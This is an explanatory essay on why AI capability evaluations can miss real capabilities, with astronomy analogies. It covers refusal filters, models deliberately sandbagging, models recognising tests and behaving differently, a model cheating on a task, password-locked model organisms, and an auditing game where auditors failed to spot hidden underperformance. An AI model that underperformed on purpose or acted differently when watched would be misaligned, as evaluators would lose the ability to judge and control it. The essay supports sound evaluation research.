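A model may be able to do a task but refuse, or a filter may block the request before the model receives it. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 on hacking could have recorded many failures without learning whether the underlying model could do the tasks.

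*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for outside evaluators. Most of them used the model through its programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Fable 5's place. The answers did not show that the model had changed, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

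Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would limit its help with some AI-development tasks without telling the user. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of AI research skills could easily have consisted largely of such tasks. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and later noted that Anthropic had walked back the policy after an outcry from researchers.

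More than one company uses such filtering. *FUSE* compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. Some services also silently dropped a large share of requests, which is different from a model refusing them. Developers can avoid this problem in their own tests by turning off the filters and using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Outside evaluators can do so only if the developer gives them access.

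A close parallel is the methane in Earth's ancient oceans that microbes consumed before it reached the air.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may sandbag (deliberately underperform) because it was instructed to fail or because researchers trained it to. It may also sandbag without such instructions or training. The evidence for these three cases differs a great deal.

It is easy to show that models can underperform when told to. Users often ask them to play weaker characters, and a model that can imitate a struggling student can also give wrong answers on an exam. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the prompt alone can cause strategic underperformance, and that the effect is much stronger than earlier tests with handwritten prompts had suggested. This matters for a real evaluation if someone who controls the prompt wants a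 low score. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that an AI company could have this motive once regulators attach duties to high scores, though it does not accuse any company of having acted on it.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained models to underperform deliberately so that another team could try to identify them. These models show that a capability can be present and stay hidden throughout a test. Because the researchers intended to produce this behaviour, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

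Spontaneous sandbagging would be the most worrying explanation, but it has the least evidence. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a misaligned model might recognise a test of its hacking skills and perform badly on purpose, leading its developer to protect it with weak security, but they do not report a case. SecureBio also lists sandbagging as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively resolved.

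Spontaneous sandbagging may still happen without being noticed, because successful sandbagging looks just like inability. The shortage of known cases is therefore a non-detection, made with methods whose sensitivity is uncertain. But the shortage is also no reason to think that sandbagging is common. For now, an evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score has much better grounds to suspect the tools, the budget or a filter than sandbagging.

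Astronomy has no real counterpart to an AI system that hides a capability from its evaluation. The instrument missed the microbes in Cockell's Arctic rock because a few millimetres of stone covered them, not because they were avoiding it.

### Models that recognise a test

Models may sandbag only when they recognise a test, and many are now good at this. Estimates of how often they recognise tests depend on whether researchers ask them, read what they write or examine their internal activity.

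*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts that included both. It reports the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones. A 2025 study found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

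Part of a model's skill at recognising tests may have little to do with the tests themselves. Li and colleagues found that every model rated real conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of models that wrote the conversations can raise or lower the scores. The experiment also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that it considers the question unprompted.

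Researchers who read what models write during tests report very different rates of reasoning about being evaluated. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, did this in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15% in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models, but Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. Each rate describes a model on a particular set of tests and is hard to interpret without details of those tests.

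*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro generated reasoning that described a scenario as probably fictional.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found in each a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at most 6.1% of any model's answers showed even weak signs of test awareness. The two measures were also almost unrelated across prompts. An evaluator who searches the transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" could therefore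 miss most cases.

Anthropic has combined the two approaches by checking whether signs of awareness inside a model are connected to its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such a connection in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

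### Does recognising a test change the result?

The effect varies widely between models and tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests examined what a model does when it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

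Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found something similar in the reasoning of a single model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. To test whether these beliefs affected compliance, they inserted such statements into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 statements shifted compliance in the expected direction.

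*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment with a newer model that at first seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen. On a task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. However, the line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", so it hinted at the purpose of the test as well as telling the model that it was being tested. The experiment used one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

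Other researchers have altered models' internal activity to change their awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that this changes how readily models comply with harmful requests. Some models complied more when researchers increased their awareness, perhaps because the consequences no longer seemed real, but Qwen3 complied about twice as often when researchers reduced it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Its good behaviour in the original tests had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

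There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can have little effect on its behavior. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model voices this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that in open models, the ability to detect a test is only weakly related to behaving differently in one. High awareness is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently when tested, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

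A model that rarely says it is being tested may still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use, then removed every statement about tests from its reasoning. The difference in how often it followed the habit remained, at 7 percentage points in that model and 65 in another. Because they trained the habit into the models deliberately, the experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them, but not how often this happens without such training.

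Nearly all these experiments measure what models tend to do rather than what they can do. None shows that a released model failed a hacking or biology problem it could have solved because it recognised that it was being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri's results suggest what is probably the most likely way for test awareness to cause a false negative on a capability test. A model may refuse because it mistakes the capability test for a test of its boundaries, and a refusal scores zero.

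The closest astronomical parallel is the Viking oven, which may also have changed what it was measuring by destroying organic matter in the soil.

### Tasks that leave the capability out

Even a model performing at its best can show only the skills that its evaluation tasks require. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight AI companies tested whether their models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Many of the tests were automatically marked question sets that left out hands-on laboratory skill and barely covered, if at all, the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory.

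Such gaps affect passes and failures differently, though critics often cite them as a reason to distrust the tests. If a test covers one necessary part of an attack, a model that fails lacks something the attack requires, but a model that passes may still be unable to help with the rest. Ho and Berg therefore consider a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a good score highly ambiguous. SecureBio agrees that a poor score can help rule out a risk, if the evaluators got the best performance out of the model.

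This argument fails if the test demands something that an attacker can do without. In one test that Ho and Berg discuss, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct version, so a model that can't find the errors might still be useful in other ways. Similarly, AISI tests autonomy with simplified tasks and "precursors", skills that it expects a model to need before it can do something hazardous. Failing at a precursor is good evidence that a model lacks the hazardous ability only if that ability depends on the precursor, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can be sure these abilities will appear in the expected order.

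A test can also hide a capability by supplying the help that the model would have given. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' scores on every set of problems except one. On that set, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that this was because everyone had received the most important scientific paper on the subject. Participants no longer had to find the relevant research, so the test could not show whether AI would have helped them find it. On another set of virology problems, AI raised novices' average score from 0.051 to 0.277, so someone who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that AI was no use to novices in virology.

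In the same study, novices with AI sometimes scored higher than the AI models did on their own. Evaluators who test a model alone can therefore miss what a person could do with it. They can also miss what the model could do with other software. The jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart describe came from giving a model better software to work with. In Turtayev and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o solved 79 challenges with its own plans and 81 with plans from a second model, o1-preview, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

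A measure that combines several steps can hide an AI's help with one of them. Hong and colleagues found no benefit from AI when they counted only the novices who completed the main series of laboratory tasks. But among participants who stayed for the full trial, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it. This was the only task with a statistically significant difference, and one such result among several comparisons could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the main measure did not show it because very few people in either group completed the other tasks.

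An AI evaluation can miss a capability just as Viking could have missed life on Mars. Viking sampled surface soil, so no improvement to its instruments would have let it find microbes living deeper underground.

### Wrong scores

Some tasks are impossible, and others have an answer key that rejects the right answer. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 of the 100 InterCode challenges as unsolvable in their test environment. Twelve needed internet resources that were not available, two required a model that can see images, and one depended on a website that had changed since the challenge's author wrote the answer. Even a perfect hacker would have scored no more than 85% on the full set. GPT-4's original score of 40 out of 100 rises to 47% if only the other 85 challenges count. Turtayev and colleagues also corrected a challenge whose answer key had the flag in the wrong format.

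Scores can also depend on which of a model's answers evaluators count. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each problem and gave credit if any of them was correct. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The effect was strongest on the medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Evaluators who count only the last answer will sometimes miss a dangerous answer that the model can produce. But the last answer may be the better guide to what an amateur would get from the model, because an amateur might not recognise the good one.

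Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges, which introduces another kind of error. *FUSE* compared its AI judge with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated models' resistance to misuse about 24 points higher than the experts did, which made the models look safer. It also rated the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher, which made them look more dangerous. The judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts, so it was still useful for comparing them, but errors this large could easily put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

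Human reviewers make mistakes too. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 for cheating, the automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work suggested that the grader was wrong. Only a closer look at the code showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from the ones the model had used, and that the grader had been right. A reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have overruled the grader and recorded a false negative.

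A low score can also be correct but misleading if the test is hard even for experts. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, on questions in their own specialities. A model that scored 25% on the same test would have done better than the experts did on average.

The closest astronomical counterpart to a wrong score is the Viking team's decision to dismiss the two chlorine compounds that their instrument had recorded.

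### Changes after the test

Even a correct negative result applies only to the system tested. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos Preview to evaluate before the model's release in April 2026, and AISI later tested a newer version under the same name. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's large simulated cyberattacks. The earlier version had therefore not completed both, and a report that "Mythos Preview" could not do so would have been out of date once the newer version existed.

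Developers often continue to train a model after its first tests, so changes like this are common. Barnett and Thiergart add that users can train a model further if they obtain its weights, and that new supporting software can make an unchanged model more capable. AISI expects that as tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded groups can use today. A model that can't complete an attack on a $10 budget this year may be able to on the same budget next year, even if nobody changes the model.

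Safeguards can also be tightened or loosened. When Anthropic withdrew its silent limits on AI-development tasks, users gained access to abilities that tests of the limited version would have understated. Anthropic planned from the start to lift Mythos 5's safeguards for trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 with its filters on could provide some evidence of what the public can do with it, but none of what those partners can do.

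Planets also change, though rarely fast enough to matter to their observers. A distant observer searching Earth for oxygen would have found none 3 billion years ago, but would probably have found it by about 500 million years ago.

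## Can evaluators tell a hidden capability from a missing one?

Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks a capability or is holding it back. But they can test methods for telling the two apart on models whose abilities they already know. Researchers create these models, which serve as positive controls, by training them to hide an ability that the researchers can still measure. If a method doesn't bring out the ability, that is a false negative, and researchers can count how often this happens.

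### Models with a known hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Someone who knows the password can measure a model's full ability, while someone else tries to recover that ability without the password.

The experiment needed a definition of a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the capability. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings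 it out.

They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model usually ended up better than that model but well below its own performance with the password.

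If evaluators have no correct examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This also often worked, but it depended on the locked model already producing some good answers. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model's initial answers were very poor.

A positive control can be too easy. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if a few turns of prompting are enough to make a model reveal its ability, a method's success shows only that the model was weak. A control also fails if the model has lost the ability, because no method could then recover it. They therefore want a control that keeps withholding its knowledge under pressure but still has it. To check that the knowledge is still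 there, they look for the correct answer in the model's private reasoning.

They also want the model to be selective, withholding answers only where its overseer would fail too. They study models that find security flaws in code and hide them, and such a model would give itself away if it failed to report obvious flaws. Every earlier model they tested fell short on at least one of the three properties.

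### An auditing game with five models

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges from InterCode-CTF. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not hold back, but Baobab and Maple behaved oddly in other ways, such as switching languages partway through an answer. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were holding back and on which tests. They could compare each model with a small one they knew was honest.

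In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts with the help of AI tools and tried many different prompts. They also used simple classifiers, called probes, to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was holding back.

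| Model | Truth | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of holding back to each model that did so, and at most 50% to each benign one. This rule probably led them to exaggerate. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its answers on a reasoning test where it was not holding back.

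The only model the auditors approved in the first phase was hiding something, so their approval, taken at face value, was evidence of concealment. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that careful people with plenty of time can do worse than guessing.

The auditors' expectations caused some of the false alarms. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, altered only to look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Baobab scored 49.9% on a science exam, and an AI tool that read its transcripts suggested that the model might be aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong.

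Prompting misled the auditors too. They reasoned that a model that was holding back might improve much more than a benign one when they changed the prompt. They tried Bible verses, for example, which should not help an honest model. But benign models also improved with some irrelevant prompts, and each responded to different ones, so the auditors could not use the comparison model to judge how much improvement was normal. The probes did better on Cedar. Their scores were clearly raised on many tests, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. The probes did not work on Oak.

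In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one problem from the test. On every test they tried, Cedar then scored at least as high as it did with its password, and the auditors correctly changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. Instead, they trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking and wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking example, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

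Training on one correct example of the right task therefore recovered the full hidden ability of both models. That is encouraging, but two successes are weak evidence about how often the method would fail. The earlier formula for zero successes, applied here to zero failures, gives a 95% upper limit of 78% on the method's failure rate. Cedar and Oak were also versions of the same original model, so the two trials were not really independent.

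The results depended heavily on how difficult the controls were. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors identified one of the two models that were holding back, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. If the researchers had stopped there, they might have concluded that reading transcripts and changing prompts worked fairly well.

### When a benign model also improves

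Training raised some benign models' scores as well. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science exam, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. An auditor who sees a 10-point gain therefore can't be sure the model was holding back.

This is a serious problem for detection if few models hold back. Suppose 5% of models do, and training produces a gain of at least 10 points in 95% of those models and in 30% of benign ones. If auditors accused every model that showed such a gain, only 14% of the accused models would have held back.

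Putting an upper bound on a capability is easier than telling whether it was hidden or missing. Suppose the threshold for concern is a score of 60%, and a model scores 40% before training and 50% afterwards. The model is below the threshold whether the extra 10 points were hidden or new. If the score rises to 70% instead, the evaluator should treat the model as potentially dangerous, and the worst result of a mistake is unnecessary safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging from their evaluations instead of relying on methods to detect it.

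Detection is still worth pursuing. If a model has been deliberately misleading its developer, the developer needs to know, and not only to correct one test score. Training the model until it performs well could remove the behaviour from that test without revealing that it had ever occurred.

### Does training reveal an ability or teach it?

If training taught models everything they showed afterwards, evaluators could not use a high score to infer what the models could do before. One result from the auditing game clearly did come from teaching. After seeing one example game of tic-tac-toe, most models, including benign ones, won or drew almost every time. Their opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model could copy the example.

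But one worked problem can't contain the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of different ones. So when a single coding example restores most of a model's performance on other coding problems, the model must have had most of that skill already. Greenblatt and colleagues found further evidence when they trained locked models on answers as poor as the models' own. This slightly raised the share of correct answers on two of four tasks, and the models can hardly have learned from poor answers how to give better ones. *Hypotheses for what is going on* cautions that researchers have observed this effect, which it calls "weak sample unlocking", only in very weak models.

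Training can also do both. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges after training on one example, but only about 13 when the researchers supplied its password. At least some of the difference probably came from skills, or habits such as using the tools properly, that Oak did not show even when it was not holding back. An evaluator who assumed that training had only revealed hidden ability would have greatly overestimated how much Oak had hidden.

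Evaluators could estimate how much training taught the suspected model by giving the same training to a similar model that they know is not holding back. If that similar model gains 10 points and the suspected model gains 35, teaching is unlikely to explain all of the larger gain. Whether it matters for risk that the skill was hidden or newly taught depends on who will have access to the model. People who can download and train it could teach it the same skill, but people who can only prompt it could not.

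### Answers that are worse than guessing

Evaluators can also look for hidden knowledge by checking whether a model scores worse than it would by guessing. Psychologists use this idea to identify patients who fake memory loss or other impairments. Suppose a patient answers 100 questions, each with two options. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 30 or fewer is about 1 in 25,000, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

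A score below chance is strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake don't score that low. A score near chance is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, so psychologists combine the test with others.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small language models. The questions came from four subjects and had ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and gave each one 500 questions per subject. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

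The method failed on all three models, although none of them used a sophisticated strategy. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did get worse, but mainly because it chose E or F for more than half of its answers. It sometimes chose correct answers by accident because it was not avoiding them. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to be failing.

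Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, their scores fell as low as 2.4%. The method therefore failed partly because the instruction to "underperform" did not specify how. More capable models might interpret that instruction differently, and Cacioli does not claim that the method would fail on them.

Llama's preference for certain letters suggested another possible test. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the answer options to different letters and ran the models again on 2,000 questions. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% in the new one, even though every question now had a different answer under E. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was E and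 4% when it was A. When Llama answered honestly, its overall accuracy was 38% and it chose each letter about equally often.

An evaluator could easily check for this pattern without access to the model's internal workings. However, only one of the three models showed it, and nobody knows how often honest models would show it under unusual or stressful prompts. Cacioli's planned test of individual questions was also inconclusive, since Llama kept the same letter on only 37% of them, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance. The pattern appears in the totals but does not predict particular answers well. Cacioli suggests that the check may be least useful for the most sophisticated models, which evaluators worry about most.

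### Recovering answers from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to interfere with whatever suppresses its answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt that added random noise to the numbers that make up a model. This normally makes a model worse, but models that were holding back often improved before they deteriorated. The auditing game's researchers later tried a version of this method on Cedar and Oak. On tasks where the models held back, their best score with noise averaged 9% higher than their normal score, but it was also 4% higher on tasks where they did not hold back. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a model that was holding back.

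In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues targeted particular components instead. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which move information between parts of a text. The researchers measured which heads tended to vary together when a model answered honestly, and sorted them into groups. When they prompted the model to give wrong answers, the heads within each group varied together less. This happened in all four models they tested, and rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect.

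They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. When a Mistral model was under instructions to fail, this raised its accuracy on 13,228 general-knowledge questions by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on how they measured the connections. Switching off randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. When the model was answering honestly, switching off the selected heads reduced its accuracy by at most 0.25 points, so the intervention did little damage to the model's knowledge.

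The largest gains came from adjusting the selected heads with a small amount of training on four correct examples. The next table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples. The ranges show the typical variation between training runs.

| Model told to fail | Accuracy before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 68% ± 9 | 71% ± 3 |
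| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 74% ± 12 | 77% ± 2 |

The average improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is small, but the results are much more consistent. That matters to an evaluator who can do only one or two training runs and might otherwise get a poor result by chance.

The results were different for two password-locked models. Their accuracy was only 18% to 39% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 52% after the new method. Putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as the new method or better, with 58% for one model and 51% for the other. But in the auditing game, fine-tuning on one example recovered everything and prompting was unreliable. The two studies used different models and training procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differ. No method was best in both, so it makes sense for an evaluator to try several and use the highest score.

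Niyigaba and colleagues chose which heads to target by comparing a model's honest and dishonest activity. In most of their experiments, they knew which was which because they had chosen the prompt for each. An evaluator who suspects a model of holding back has no such labels. For the locked models, the researchers instead started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to a correct answer, and treated the result as honest. This worked fairly well on those models, but it depends on the phrase bringing out at least part of the hidden ability.

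*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also proposes using knowledge of a model's internal workings to bring out withheld abilities. It warns that the same knowledge could help someone train a model that is harder to unlock, so a method that works today may become less sensitive.

### When does a low score set an upper limit?

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what a developer has to assume before treating a test score as a limit on what a model will do after release. One worry is that users will get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Redwood Research thinks the developer can address this by comparing the evaluators' skill and effort with the users'. A team of 100 full-time contractors can probably do more with a model than a few lone terrorists, but not more than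 everybody who works on open-source AI.

The other worry is that the model will perform better in real use than it did in the test, because it was holding back or because something in the test limited its performance. Redwood Research describes two arguments a developer could make against this possibility, one based on prompting and the other on fine-tuning.

The prompting argument starts with a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to assist with any request, including harmful ones. The developer has to list every plausible reason this model might underperform, and could easily miss some. For example, a model that has learned to imitate people may do badly at a task that people are bad at, even if it could do the task well in some other way.

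The developer then argues that helpful-only training has removed most of the behaviours on the list. This is plausible for a general reluctance to cause harm, which would show up often during that training, but much less plausible for holding back only on a few important tests, because the training may never include anything like them.

The developer has to argue that whatever remains is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out that holding back would be useful, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as other models do. At the time, Redwood Research thought models were barely capable of the reasoning needed to hold back, but that is now a weaker defence because many newer models can recognise tests. The auditing game is also a warning against relying on whether a pattern of scores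 looks natural, since Cedar's looked natural to the auditors and Yew's did not.

A developer who can't show that a model is unlikely to hold back can try to train the behavior away. The fine-tuning argument requires that the model also holds back on the training tasks, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, the training may not change how it performs on that task. The auditors made the mistake of relying on such training with Oak when they trained it on other tasks and concluded that it was probably benign.

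Training must also penalise underperformance. If human experts write the examples, a model that is better than the experts will learn only to match them. Greenblatt and colleagues showed how this can happen in an experiment with a weaker model's answers. Expert examples can also limit a model that works differently from people. On one set of AI research tasks, AI systems checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts might have made them worse.

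Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. It may fail because there are too few examples, or because the model holds back so rarely that doing so barely affects its training score. Reinforcement learning can also fail because it can't strengthen a good answer that the model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the abilities of models they had trained to hold back, but training on examples recovered them quickly. Redwood Research suggests that people could also propose strategies and check whether the model follows them.

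A developer needs only one of the two arguments to work, but using both gives more protection. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hold back, and a 90% chance that each of the three requirements for fine-tuning is met, given that the earlier ones are. Training would then remove the behaviour with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance that a capable model holds back and still does so after training is about 2.7%, compared with 10% without the training. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, this is how much deliberate underperformance contributes to h, the chance that the whole test is blind.

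### Do artificial controls resemble natural ones?

All these estimates of how well the methods work come from models that researchers told or trained to hold back. The methods might work better or worse on a model that held back without being told or deliberately trained to.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect that a naturally hidden capability would be harder to unlock than one hidden behind a password. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas natural hiding might depend on the situation in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the locked models to be good at the tasks, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover. To check whether it mattered that they had added the lock after the initial training, they trained some very small models with the lock from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but needed two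 to four times as many examples. This is reassuring about one difference between artificial and natural hiding, though the models were tiny and the task was a toy one.

Models that are told to hold back can be misleadingly easy to unlock. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* reports that some successful methods worked by making models worse at following prompt instructions in general, including the instruction to hold back. The same methods might do nothing to a model that holds back without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues' largest gains also came from models that were following a prompt, so the same effect may partly explain those gains.

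There are also reasons to expect natural hiding to be easier to detect. Training had taught Cedar and Oak when to hold back, so they did not need to work it out. A model without such training might have to reason about whether it was being tested and which questions to get wrong, and evaluators could look for that reasoning in what it writes. It might also have a clearer internal representation of its own dishonesty, which would help probes detect it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises both possibilities but has no natural cases to test them on.

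Redwood Research thinks researchers can reduce this uncertainty by testing methods on models that hold back in many different ways. In theory, training should work on most of them, because "do not hold back" is a simple rule that a model should be able to learn from a few examples. If training succeeds on a varied set of artificial controls, it would fail on natural hiding only if natural hiding differed from all of them in some important way. This argument is reasonable, but the conflicting results for password-locked models suggest that success does not yet carry over reliably even from one artificial control to another.

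Researchers can't build a positive control for some abilities, because they must be able to bring out the full ability themselves to know how much a method missed. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns over a month of work in ways its developers don't know how to train or measure. If the model held back that ability, no existing control would show whether the developers' methods could find it.

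## Where does the comparison between planets and AI systems break down?

A negative result is easier to check in AI than in astronomy, because researchers can build positive controls for many AI capabilities but can't build an inhabited planet. Other differences put AI evaluators at a disadvantage, and the biggest is how much harm a mistake can do. If astronomers overlook life on a distant planet, nobody on Earth is harmed, and they can look again with a better telescope. A developer that overlooks a dangerous capability may give it to millions of people.

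### Why astronomers can afford to miss life

Arthur and colleagues expect searches of exoplanets (planets around other stars) to miss a lot of life, but they call this a "second-order" problem. They think astronomers should tolerate many false negatives until there is convincing evidence of life somewhere. The aim is to find one inhabited planet rather than count them all. There are a huge number of planets to check, and Arthur and colleagues are fairly optimistic that life is common, mainly because it appeared so quickly on Earth.

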